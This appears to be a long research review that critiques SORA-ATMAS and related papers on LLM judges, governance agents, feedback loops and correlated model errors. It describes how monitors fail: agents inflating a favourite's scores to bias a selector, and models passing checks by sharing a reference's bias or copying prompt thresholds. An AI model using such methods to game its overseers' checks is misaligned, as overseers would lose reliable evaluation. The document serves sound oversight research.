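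Only a theorem addresses the effect of a degraded judge. It sets an upper limit on regret, the total loss from not always choosing the best agent. The limit grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is 1 minus the judge's false-positive rate minus its false-negative rate. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes, δ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.25 times that for a perfect judge. With both rates at 30%, it is 2.5 times that for a perfect judge. With both at 50%, the verdicts carry no information and the theorem gives no limit.

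The theorem assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent. Suppose agent X succeeds 70% of the time and agent Y 60%. The judge wrongly fails 10% of each agent's successes, but wrongly passes 10% of X's failures and 40% of Y's. It will then report success rates of 66% for X and 70% for Y. More evidence makes this worse by raising the controller's confidence that Y is better. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a biased judge could entrench poor routing. They calibrate theirs on 200 human-labelled examples and use automatic checks where they can, which should help if someone also compares the judge's error rates across agents.

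SORA could adopt the record-keeping without the judge. It already computes every model's error in every round, so it could average those errors over the last 20 rounds and switch models only when the difference is larger than chance would explain. It could also stop requesting three answers each time. But errors in the reference would still affect the record, because averaging removes only random variation.

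### Limits on the selector's authority

A selector has considerable power even if it never acts on its own. *Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) defines selection power as the ability to influence outcomes by shaping the options, controlling which ones reach the decision-maker, and framing the reasons for them. An agent could follow every rule about which actions it may take and still steer a bank towards the option the agent prefers by leaving out the alternatives.

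The proposal separates scoring from selection. A fixed procedure generates the candidates, and an AI agent may score them but can't add or remove any. A separate program then removes candidates that break hard rules, limits extreme differences in scores, and drops any candidate that is worse than another on every dimension. It also enforces some variety and minimum scores. Finally, it draws the shortlist by a weighted lottery, using random numbers that stay secret until scoring is over. Every candidate on the shortlist must come with arguments for and against it.

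The authors, who work at Grupo Santander, tested the design on 15 tasks in three financial scenarios. Their concentration index is the favourite candidate's probability of making the shortlist minus an equal share. It averaged 0.814 with all safeguards on, so the favourite made the shortlist in more than 81% of runs. When they weakened safeguards one at a time, the index stayed between 0.79 and 0.82, except in settings that blocked everything. Attempts to bias the shortlist succeeded 45% of the time under the full design. Inflating a favourite's scores worked in 83% of runs across all settings.

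De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz argue that the aim was to prevent an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, and that some concentration is acceptable. The aim is fair, but 81% is close to a guarantee. They also claim an improvement over conventional pipelines but didn't test one, and they acknowledge that they had few runs and a small pool of candidates. I think the paper describes the problem usefully but provides weak evidence for this solution.

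Selection is riskier when the selector learns. In *Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) let the selection probabilities change after each verdict on an agent's output. Without limits, the selector came to choose one agent almost exclusively, especially when it learned quickly. They therefore cap each agent's probability of selection and enforce the cap after every update. Their model assumes an evaluator that is always right, which is the case where concentration does the least harm. With a biased evaluator, a cap of 60% would still send at least 40% of cases to other agents, though it would also worsen results whenever the favourite really was the best.

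SORA holds more of this power than either design would allow. It computes the reference, decides which models pass, picks the winner and rules on the proposal. Picking the winner by lottery from the admitted models would reduce SORA's power and sacrifice little, since all of them are within 0.07 of the reference on risk and 0.05 on trust. It would also remove the bias of the highest-trust rule. Officials might reasonably dislike having to explain a lottery after a disaster. A lottery also wouldn't help in the most dangerous case, where the reference is badly wrong and the gate has already excluded the only model that was right.

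## How errors are fed back through the prompt

Once SORA has selected a model, it sends each of the other two its signed errors (the reference minus the model's own scores) and sends the selected model no correction. *SORA-ATMAS* gives this rule in its policy table, and the same line specifies a "50% adjustment" and clipping values to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if a model returned a risk of 0.60 and the reference is 0.85, its error is +0.25. Half of that is 0.125, so its next answer should be 0.725.

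Antuley and colleagues don't explain why they chose half, but halving the correction would make sense because part of any error is due to chance and won't recur. If the whole error were due to chance, adding the full correction to the next answer would make the typical error about 41% larger, while adding half would make it about 12% larger.

### Who makes the adjustment

The paper does not specify what halves the error. SORA could halve it before putting it in the prompt, or the prompt could contain the full error and tell the model to move halfway to the reference. Both methods work only if the model follows the prompt. Alternatively, ordinary code could take the model's last number, add half the error and clip the result. The gap to the reference would then halve whatever the model did, and a falling MAE would show only that the code works.

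It is unclear whether the model or the surrounding code applies the correction. Antuley and colleagues write in their account of the reasoning layer that the feedback is "injected into subsequent prompts", which suggests that the model does. But the prompt template they print has no field for a correction, and their results section describes an adjustment factor of 0.5 "clipped to [0, 1]", which sounds more like code. The clipping presumably applies to the adjusted scores, because applying it to the errors would erase every negative correction.

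### Whether a correction carries over to the next case

In normal operation, the next prompt covers a new interval with new traffic, so a correction from the last interval helps only if the model keeps making the same mistake.

Trust is a plausible example of feedback supplying a missing input, because a model may have to guess the service's record (H). In the earlier traffic case, H was 0.5 and the reference trust was 0.634. A model that guessed 0.8 for H would return about 0.733 and receive an error of about −0.10. It could work out from that error and the formulas that H must be 0.5, and its scores would really improve if it used that value from then on.

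A correction can also make an accurate estimate wrong. Suppose the model with the +0.25 error next receives a count of 12 vehicles, for which the reference risk is 0.15. It estimates 0.15, then adds half of the old error and returns 0.275, which is 0.125 too high and well outside the admission gate's limit of 0.07.

The clipping weakly suggests that corrections carry over from one case to another, although programmers often add such limits out of caution. If a correction is applied to the case it came from, the result is the midpoint between two numbers from 0 to 1, which is always in that range, so clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only when a correction from one case is added to the answer to another, as in 0.95 plus 0.10.

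It is also unclear how long a correction stays in the prompt. A corrected model may improve enough to win the next round, and winners get no feedback. If its earlier corrections don't stay in the prompt, the model could return to its old answer and lose again.

### Results over three iterations

Antuley and colleagues ran three iterations, numbered 0 to 2. Each domain agent processed 20 requests per iteration, and all three language models answered each request. The paper shows the errors per iteration only in charts, but it gives p-values from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether paired measurements tend to change in the same direction. Each model has two unlabelled p-values, presumably for two comparisons between iterations.

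| Domain | Model | p-values | Reported course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | GPT | 0.1088 / 0.1797 | Lowest error at iteration 0 |
| Weather | DeepSeek | 0.000078 / 0.000120 | Lowest trust error by iteration 2 |
| Weather | Grok | 0.000124 / 0.000124 | Error fell |
| Traffic | GPT | 0.000087 / 0.000087 | Trust error fell |
| Traffic | DeepSeek | 0.000077 / 0.000166 | Trust error fell |
| Traffic | Grok | 0.006459 / 0.002968 | Lowest error throughout |
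| Fire | GPT | 0.0455 / 0.0455 | Error fell |
| Fire | DeepSeek | 0.0339 / 0.0339 | Selected at iteration 0 by the fallback; lowest trust error by iteration 2 |
| Fire | Grok | 0.000175 / 0.000175 | Error fell |

Nearly all of the improvement was in trust. Risk errors were small from the start and stayed small.

*SORA-ATMAS* reports the size of the improvement inconsistently. The abstract gives a 35% reduction in MAE "on average", while the list of contributions gives "up to" 35%. Both can be true only if every reduction was 35%. This mismatch appears in both the preprint and the journal version. The conclusion applies the 35% figure only to trust. For comparison, if both losing models halved their errors each round and the winner's error stayed the same, the three percentage reductions would average 33% after one round and 50% after two.

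The paper doesn't note that its p-values for GPT in weather and fire could come from changes in only a few of the 20 requests. The test ignores requests whose error didn't change. With its usual approximation, it gives exactly GPT's weather values of 0.1088 and 0.1797 when three and two requests changed, respectively, all in the same direction. GPT's fire value of 0.0455 fits four requests whose errors all changed by the same amount. If all 20 errors changed in the same direction, the p-value would be about 0.00009, which is close to GPT's values in traffic. Other patterns could produce the same figures, but these are the simplest. GPT's reported improvement in fire may therefore rest on four requests, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for running 18 tests.

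In five of the nine rows, the two p-values are identical. Halving by code would produce this, because it shrinks every error by the same proportion and preserves the ranking of the changes. Language models that chose their own numbers could also produce it, especially when almost every error falls, so this is only weak evidence that code did the halving.

The paper's feedback explanation does not easily account for the improvement in the selected models. Grok had the lowest traffic error in all three iterations, and selected models get no feedback, yet Grok's error also fell significantly. The same is true of DeepSeek in the fire domain. SORA selects a model for each interval, so Grok may not have been selected for some individual requests and may have received corrections for those. Otherwise, something other than feedback was reducing the errors. For example, the cases might have become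 easier.

Conditions in the fire domain clearly changed at some point, from a risk above 0.9 with trust below 0.2 to a risk of about 0.1 with trust above 0.6. Antuley and colleagues report that more models passed the gate by iteration 2. But while the reference trust was below 0.2, an accurate model had to fall below the fire domain's floor of 0.65. If the reference trust rose between iterations, more models would have passed even without feedback.

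The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a comparison group of models that received no corrections. Antuley and colleagues claim only "empirically observed" convergence, with no theoretical guarantee, but they still attribute it to the feedback, which the experiment can't establish.

### What full compliance would do

Suppose the case stays the same and a model makes every correction exactly. After k rounds, its gap to the reference is:

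gap = initial gap × (½)^k

This formula contains no term for the truth, so the gap shrinks at the same rate whether the reference is right or wrong.

If risk meant the probability of a jam within 30 minutes, and jams followed 55% of reports like this one, the true value would be 0.55. SORA's reference is 0.85, and the model starts at 0.60.

| Round | Model's risk score | Gap to the reference (0.85) | Error against the truth (0.55) |
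|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.0625 | 0.2375 |

The gap to the reference falls by 75%, while the true error becomes almost five times as large. With further rounds, the true error approaches 0.30, which is the error of the reference itself.

The admission gate makes this worse. It rejects the model in rounds 0 and 1, when its answers are closer to the truth, and admits it on risk in round 2. The city's response also changes, because SORA restricts proposals with a risk above 0.70. A score of 0.60 would have allowed approval if trust was high enough, but 0.7875 doesn't. One more round would bring the model to about 0.819, which counts towards a joint response across domains.

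A flawed reference can still improve the model's answers. If the model keeps complying, its answer ends up more accurate whenever the truth is closer to the reference than to the model's first answer. For a single correction to help, the truth only has to lie more than a quarter of the way from the model's answer to the reference. If the truth in the example were 0.70, the first correction would reduce the error from 0.10 to 0.025. The second would raise it to 0.0875 and the third to about 0.119, which is worse than where the model started. The MAE would fall in every one of these rounds, so the city couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

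The feedback also weakens one of the system's safeguards. Antuley and colleagues list disagreement between models as a partial defence against spoofed sensors and other attacks, but the correction pulls both losing models towards the same number. If someone tampered with the vehicle count, disagreement from those two models might be the only warning, and after a few rounds in which they fully followed the correction, it would be too small to notice.

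### Scores after the answer is known

A model's last answer plus its signed error equals the reference (in the example, 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85). If the next prompt repeats the case and includes both the previous answer and its error, it contains the solution. A spreadsheet could add the two figures and achieve an MAE of zero without any information about traffic. Sending only half the error doesn't prevent this if the model has the halving rule, because it can double the number.

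It is unclear whether the three iterations used the same cases. A signed-rank test needs pairs, which suggests that each request had a counterpart in the next iteration. If the counterpart was the same case, the later scores measure how well a model follows a numerical instruction. This ability is useful to a city that wants its models to apply a policy consistently, but the later scores are weak evidence of how the model would score a new road.

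A test of learning would have to use new cases. The operator could prepare 100 traffic cases with different vehicle counts and service records, give corrections on 50 of them, and score the models on the other 50 without disclosing those reference values. The same models would answer the same held-out cases under three conditions:

- with no corrections in the prompt
- with the true corrections from the first 50 cases
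- with the same corrections, but with their signs reversed

If the true corrections lower the error on the held-out cases compared with no corrections, the models have learned something that transfers to new cases. The reversed corrections show how far a model follows feedback that contradicts its other evidence. A model that follows them as readily as the true ones offers no protection against a bad reference. The held-out cases need to vary widely, because a model could do well on 50 near-identical traffic jams by adding the same constant to every answer.

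Even a good result would show only that the models had learned SORA's formulas. To find out whether they had become better at judging traffic, the operator would also have to score the held-out answers against what happened on the road.

### Feedback from a simulation

Other systems put a language model in a similar loop but run or measure each proposal before returning an error. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) used such a system to calibrate a simulation of anal cancer, adjusting its unknown settings until its output matched the published rate of new cancers at each age. The settings were the yearly probabilities that a precancerous lesion regresses, one for each of the ten five-year age groups from 30–34 to 75–79.

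In each iteration, the language model proposes ten probabilities and writes a short rationale. A program runs the simulation with those values and returns the simulated cancer rates, an overall error, and the error for each age group. The next prompt includes this whole history. After a set number of iterations, the program keeps the best set of values tried.

The model gets detailed feedback here too, and the prompt includes the target from the start. But the target is a curve of cancer rates, and the model has to propose lesion probabilities. If the simulation produces too many cancers at age 60, the model still has to work out which probabilities to change and by how much. It can't lower its error by repeating a number from the prompt, because each proposal goes through the simulation before scoring.

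Gómez-Guillén and colleagues compared the method with two numerical optimisers. BAxUS builds a statistical model of the error and uses it to choose the next trial, and Nelder–Mead is a much older search method. The language model needed 16 runs of the simulation, compared with 110 for BAxUS and several hundred to several thousand for Nelder–Mead, and its median best error was substantially lower than theirs. The researchers then added a clinical constraint, given to the language model as plain text, that regression must not become more likely with age. With this constraint, the language model and BAxUS reached similar errors, and both did better than Nelder–Mead. Each iteration takes longer with the language model, so the method suits slow simulations.

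A close fit doesn't prove that the ten probabilities are right. The researchers note that observational data only partly determine the parameters of such models, so different settings may produce nearly the same curve. The loop also depends on the accuracy of the simulation and the published rates. Still, those rates come from patients, and the language model can't influence them.

### Feedback from recorded measurements

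The best evidence on how much of such an improvement carries over comes from air-quality sensors. A battery-powered sensor saves energy by taking fewer readings, but misses changes between them. *Agentic LLM Compilation of Adaptive Sampling Policies for Low-Power IoT Sensing* (Boyouk, Behnamian and Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, 2026) used language models to write short rules for when to take the next reading. A rule might schedule it in one hour if the last two readings differed by more than a set amount, and in 12 hours otherwise.

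A program ran each set of rules on 43,824 hourly readings of fine-particle pollution in Beijing. It counted how many readings the sensor would have taken and measured how well those readings reconstructed the full record. The model then received the best rules so far, their scores, and the energy budgets at which a conventional method still did better. Each run started with 12 proposals made without feedback, followed by eight rounds of 12 more, for a total of 108. Four models completed five runs each.

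Boyouk and colleagues summarise the trade-off between energy and accuracy in one score, with a theoretical maximum of 100. The mean score rose from 76.98 without feedback to 81.92 after eight rounds of it, and 71% of the gain came from the first round. When the sensor could take at most 20% of the readings, the mean reconstruction error fell from 27.45 to 23.58.

These gains alone wouldn't show that feedback helped, because the program keeps every good set of rules. The score can't fall, and even random proposals would raise it over time. To compare, Boyouk and colleagues ran a random search with at least 300 proposals per run. Its median score was 80.25, compared with 82.11 for the language models. With only 108 proposals, random search reached 73.99 and NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, reached 77.40. The language models' advantage was that they needed fewer proposals, since NSGA-II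 caught up after about 1,660 and was ahead at 84.11 after 3,000.

They then ran the kind of test that SORA-ATMAS lacks. In six new runs, the models received feedback only on data from 2010 to 2013, and the program scored the resulting rules on 2014. The lead over random search fell by about 42%, from 2.44 points on the earlier data to 1.42 on 2014, but was positive in all six runs. Five of the six runs used Claude Fable 5, so this is mostly evidence about one model on one series.

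Both references come from deterministic calculations, but the sensor program compares each reconstruction with an instrument's readings, while SORA compares each score with another score. Even with the sensor program's sound standard, over 40% of the apparent advantage was specific to the data that supplied the feedback. A similar or larger share of SORA's 35% could also be specific to its feedback data, and nobody can estimate that share without held-out cases.

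### When feedback makes results worse

On the held-out year, the language models' sensor rules did worse than random search at the tightest energy budget, which allowed at most 10% of the readings. Their reconstruction error was 35.06, compared with 31.81 for random search. In the main experiment, which used the same data for feedback and scoring, the best model had been level with random search at this budget (35.29 against 35.31). An operator who saw only the main experiment's scores would have expected no loss from using the models' rules.

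Extra instructions can also do harm, as the mixed results of the healthcare tests in *When Agent Governance Helps* showed. The framework in those tests doesn't return signed errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about SORA, but they are a good reason to measure each model with and without corrections, in each domain, before turning the feedback on.

SORA's scoring ignores the written explanations, so it could also miss harm to them. Suppose a correction raises a model's risk score from 0.60 to 0.725, although nothing on the road has changed. The model still has to explain the new score, and an explanation based on the traffic would be misleading. An official who later read the log could mistake that explanation for an independent assessment of the road.

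## How a reference comes to share errors with the models it judges

A governance agent can measure a model's distance from the reference but not from the truth. A short algebraic derivation relates these two distances and shows when the model closest to the reference is also the most accurate.

### Distance and accuracy

Let a be the model's error, meaning its score minus the true value, and let b be the reference's error. The true value cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them is a − b. Squaring this gap and averaging over many cases gives:

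average of (a − b)² = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab

The first term on the right is the model's own squared error, which is what the city wants to know. The second is the same for every model, since all are scored against the same reference. The third depends on how the two errors vary together. If the model and the reference tend to err in the same direction, this term reduces the distance and makes the model look more accurate than it is. Ranking by distance is therefore guaranteed to match ranking by accuracy only if the average of ab is the same for every model.

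In the following invented example, all errors average zero, and the reference's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.15.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the model's errors | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with the reference's errors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model's squared error | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| Plus the reference's squared error | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Minus twice the average product | 0 | 0.0360 |
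| Squared distance from the reference | 0.0325 | 0.0090 |

Model B's squared error is more than twice model A's, yet B scores much better against the reference. B would even score better than a model that was always right, because that model's squared distance from the reference would be 0.0225, the reference's own squared error. With these spreads, B scores better than A once the correlation between B's errors and the reference's errors exceeds about 0.28.

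SORA averages the sizes of the gaps instead of squaring them, but if the errors follow a bell curve, B still has the smaller average gap, at 0.076 compared with 0.144 for A. If the two models' errors are also unrelated to each other, B is closer to the reference in about 70% of rounds, although A is closer to the truth in about 63%. With its limit of 0.07 on the risk gap, SORA would admit A in 30% of rounds and B in 54%.

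The order reverses because the reference shares errors with a model it judges, not because the reference is imprecise. If its errors were the same size but uncorrelated with those of both models, the squared distances would be 0.0325 for A and 0.045 for B, and A would win on average. A rough reference can therefore rank models correctly over enough rounds if its errors are unrelated to theirs.

A reference and a model can share a constant bias even when their errors are uncorrelated. If the reference overstates every risk by 0.10, a model that does the same matches it perfectly, while an accurate model misses it by 0.10 and fails the gate. A correlation check would not detect the shared bias because neither error varies.

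### Routes of dependence in SORA-ATMAS

SORA computes its reference before it receives the models' answers for the round, but errors in the reference can still be related to the models' errors in several ways. The table separates what the two versions of *SORA-ATMAS* describe from what a reader has to infer.

| Route | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The preprint describes SORA and the language models receiving the same vehicle count | A detector error enters both the reference and the models' scores |
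| Formulas | Both sides are supposed to follow Definitions 1 to 6 | A flaw in the definitions affects both |
| Policy thresholds | The sample traffic prompt contains 0.85 for risk and 0.55 for trust | A model may copy a threshold into its answer |
| Peer consensus | Peer reputation enters the service's record, and through it both reference values | The peers' opinions may depend on the candidate models' outputs |
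| Past decisions | The latest outcome enters the record, and SORA's repository stores "enforcement outcomes" | SORA may count its own earlier decisions as outcomes |
| Corrections | SORA sends losing models their signed errors | A model may carry the reference's past errors into new answers |

The perception route undermines the paper's motivating example. Antuley and colleagues describe a traffic agent that misreads camera images in heavy rain, infers a major accident and reroutes vehicles across the city, delaying ambulances. They argue that governance would prevent this by validating the agent's output. But if SORA calculates its reference from the same misread images, it will confirm the mistake. Its integrity checks can show that nobody altered the message in transit, but the message was wrong when the agent sent it. The abstract mentions a policy that allows rerouting only under validated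 weather conditions, which might catch this case, but the published policy table contains no such rule.

A wrong count doesn't change the ranking among models that use it without adjustment, because they all share the resulting error, but it puts a model that discounts the count at a disadvantage. Suppose the detector reports 20 vehicles at four in the morning on a nearly empty road, where the correct count would give a risk of 0.15. Two models return 0.85, while the third discounts the implausible count and returns 0.50. Measured against 0.15, the third model's error is half that of the others, but it fails the gate.

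A model could agree with the reference by copying thresholds from its prompt, without any reasoning. The sample prompt's risk threshold of 0.85 is close to the reference risk in the traffic tests, so a model that copied it would have had the near-zero risk errors that those tests found. A model that calculated the risk correctly would have had them too, and the values in the printed prompt may differ from those used in the experiments. The operator could test for copying by changing only the prompt's threshold, to 0.75, and checking whether the model's risk score also falls.

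Peer opinion has little effect in a single round, but its effect can add up. In the earlier traffic case, with half of all outcomes recorded as successes and a neutral peer reputation of 0.5, the reference averages about 0.85 for risk and 0.634 for trust over many rounds. If the peers always agree with one another, peer reputation is 1, and these averages move to 0.805 and 0.683. The change in trust is nearly as large as the 0.05 the gate allows. Antuley and colleagues write that peer reputation comes from "model alignment within the ecosystem", which suggests that the candidates' agreement with each other might help set the reference, but they don't specify what the peers base their feedback on.

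The outcome record could have a larger effect. With neutral peers, the same congested road eventually gets a reference trust of 0.75 if every outcome counts as a success and 0.53 if every outcome counts as a failure. If a success means that SORA approved the proposal, the reference consists partly of SORA's earlier verdicts. SORA based those verdicts on the winning model's scores, so a model that overstated trust in the past could have raised the reference it is now scored against.

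### The medical parallel

A similar problem can occur in studies of medical diagnostic tests. Researchers measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease. If the new test's result is part of that standard, the study has incorporation bias, which usually makes the test look more accurate than it is.

Suppose 100 of 200 patients have a disease. A new blood test detects 70 of them and gives false alarms for 10 of the 100 healthy patients. A scan detects 80 of the sick patients and never gives a false alarm, and its misses are unrelated to the blood test's misses. The doctors count a patient as sick if either result is positive.

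They will classify 104 patients as sick, 94 correctly and 10 because of the blood test's false alarms. The blood test was positive for 80 of these 104 patients, so it appears to detect 77% of cases instead of 70%. Its false-alarm rate appears to be zero instead of 10%, because every patient with a positive blood test counts as sick under this definition.

In SORA-ATMAS, the peer and outcome routes would cause incorporation bias if the candidates' outputs feed into them. The shared vehicle count is a different problem, because no model's answer becomes part of the reference. It resembles two blood tests that both react to the same harmless infection and so give false alarms for the same patients. Removing the candidates' outputs from the reference would eliminate incorporation bias, but the reference and the models would still rely on the same camera.

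### One model in every role

ComplianceAgent is close to the limiting case, because a single language model produces both the text and the verdict on it. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, describe it as a tool for checking texts against Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international law. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different instructions at each step:

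1. The model scores the text from 0 to 1 and explains the score. A text that scores above 0.80 passes, and the process ends.
2. If the text fails, the model rewrites it, using its own explanation of what was wrong.
3. The model scores the new version. It can rewrite the text up to three times.
4. The model writes a compliance label and a justification for non-specialists.
5. If the rewrites have not produced a passing score, the model drafts a case summary for a human reviewer.

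Suppose a city's privacy policy breaks the law in two places and the model recognises only one. The model mentions that breach in its explanation, removes it in its rewrite, and passes the text on the second scoring. Its justification will probably omit the other breach too, and no reviewer receives the case. The model and its reference have the same error, so the distance formula gives zero however large that error is.

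The law could serve as an outside check, but little of it reaches the scoring step. The system divides 13 legal instruments into 847 passages. When it starts, it retrieves the three passages closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" and the model summarises them. The system then scores every text with the same summary, whatever the text's subject. It searches for passages relevant to the particular text only when it writes the label, after scoring.

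Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault tested the scoring step on 15 short French texts that a language model generated and they labelled by hand. The agent classified all 15 correctly, but with so few texts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 80% to 100%. The violations were blatant; one text, for example, announced a total embargo on medicines for civilians. No text scored between 0.05 and 0.90, so the test doesn't show how the agent handles ambiguous cases.

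The researchers chose the expected score range for each text themselves and call the resulting calibration rate "partly circular". They didn't evaluate the rewrites, which they say would require a second set of labelled texts. They also list as an open question whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. This matters because a rewrite could remove an admission of an illegal practice while the practice continued.

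They also scored three of the texts five times each and found an average standard deviation of only 0.03. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a model that misses the same violation every time would be just as consistent.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

How well using several models from different companies protects against this depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Antuley and colleagues gave this protection as a reason for using three models. Shared mistakes matter even more in systems that take the reference from a language model, because they then directly affect the calculated distance.

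In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of every pair of models on each of two leaderboards. For the questions that both models answered wrongly, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. The average was 60% for 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

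Using models from different companies reduced their agreement on errors only slightly. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy made a larger difference. According to the regression, two models from different companies with average accuracy give the same answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

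These figures may exaggerate how unusual the agreement is, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose 80% of the models that answer a question wrongly choose one option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two models choosing independently with these probabilities would agree 66% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that allows for this by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how likely each wrong option is to be chosen. The adjustment helps explain why two models agree, but a governance agent faces the same problem whenever the judge and the candidate share an error, whatever the cause.

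Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy in another way. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

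Goel and colleagues found a real case similar to the example of models A and B. They asked nine judge models to mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks even after adjusting for their accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. The researchers also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

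SORA's scores are numbers, so studies of numerical errors are more directly relevant. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own for 450 résumé-job pairs. For two typical models from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This correlation may be somewhat too high, because a poor human rating makes both models appear to err in the same direction.

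Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and he concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because the outcomes are all 0 or 1, and chance alone can make forecasting errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, and their forecasts vary independently around 0.5 with a spread of 0.15. Their errors will correlate at about 0.92, because both forecasts are far too low whenever the coin lands heads and far too high whenever it lands tails. Spiro's finding about bias is more convincing. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. If any of them supplied the reference, the others would tend to score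 better for sharing its bias.

Estimates of fixed quantities avoid the coin-toss problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up or measure directly. The errors of single answers from different models correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the average errors only slightly, so a faulty key doesn't explain most of the correlation.

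Consulting more models quickly becomes less useful when their errors correlate. If the errors in n answers have the same spread and an average correlation of r, the answers carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent answers. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones. The three answers that SORA collects would be worth about 1.4.

Other results show that the correlation depends heavily on the models and the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculation problems, a task closer to applying SORA's formulas. The correlation between two models' correctness was about 0.38 to 0.65, so their failures overlapped only partly. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 within one group of models on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Those two also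 deviated least from the desired answers, which may have left less variation to correlate. In Spiro's forecasts, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The model versions and measures differ between the two studies, but a city can't assume that if two models' errors are unrelated on one task, they will also be unrelated on another.

A reference can still rank the better model first when its average correlation with the models is high. If both models in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.65 with the reference, the squared distances would be 0.013 for A and about 0.016 for B, so A would score better. With equal correlations, B scores better than A only above 0.83. The greater danger is that one candidate resembles the reference much more than another does, as with the two Qwen models. The operator can't see this from the average correlation across a group of models and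 needs the correlation for each pair.

### Whether calibration can break the circle

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether a better judge would solve the problem, but Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that it can't. They call it "semantic laundering" when a poorly supported claim gains status by passing through a trusted part of a system, without any new evidence about the world.

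In their account, a claim has support only if it rests on observations and valid rules of inference. They divide software tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and databases, provide data about the world. Computations, such as sorting or filtering, transform observations in a fixed way. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which shouldn't count as observations.

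Romanchuk and Bondar's argument concerns systems that treat generated claims and observations alike. For example, one language model claims that a task is high priority, and the system asks a second model for an expert assessment. The second model's reply comes back through a tool, so the system records it as an observation and uses it to decide whether to accept the first claim. One generated claim has now supported another, and nobody has checked the task itself. Using a better second model doesn't change this, and Romanchuk and Bondar say that calibrating it doesn't either. They present this as a theorem, but only for systems of this kind.

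Part of SORA-ATMAS fits this description. SORA makes the winning model's trust score authoritative and logs the resulting decision on a blockchain. This gives the score more status, but the system has no more information about the road than it did when the reference was calculated. The blockchain protects the record from later changes, which is valuable for an audit, but it doesn't provide evidence that the score was right.

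People trust many instruments without understanding how they work internally. A doctor relies on a blood test because researchers have tried it on patients whose condition they had established in another way. People could come to trust a language-model judge in the same way. Suppose that 80% of traffic proposals are sound, and that on a large set of cases with outcomes recorded by traffic officers, the judge passes 90% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones. If it passes a new proposal of the same kind, the probability that the proposal is sound rises from 80% to about 97%. The judge is still a generator, but its verdict is evidence because the judge has been tested against the officers' records.

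Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions leave some room for this reply. They allow new observations and "validated inference rules" to strengthen a claim, and validation on outside cases supplies the observations. Romanchuk and Bondar might answer that their definition of validated rules excludes "stochastic generation", and therefore any language model. But SORA's vehicle detector is also a trained model that makes mistakes, and people trust its counts because others have tested it on labelled images. It would be odd to accept a detector with a known error rate but reject a judge with one solely because the judge produces text.

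Their argument holds if "calibration" means adjusting a judge until it agrees with itself, with other models, or with a reference that has the same errors, because none of these brings in outside information. But their claim is too broad when it also rules out calibration against independent outcomes.

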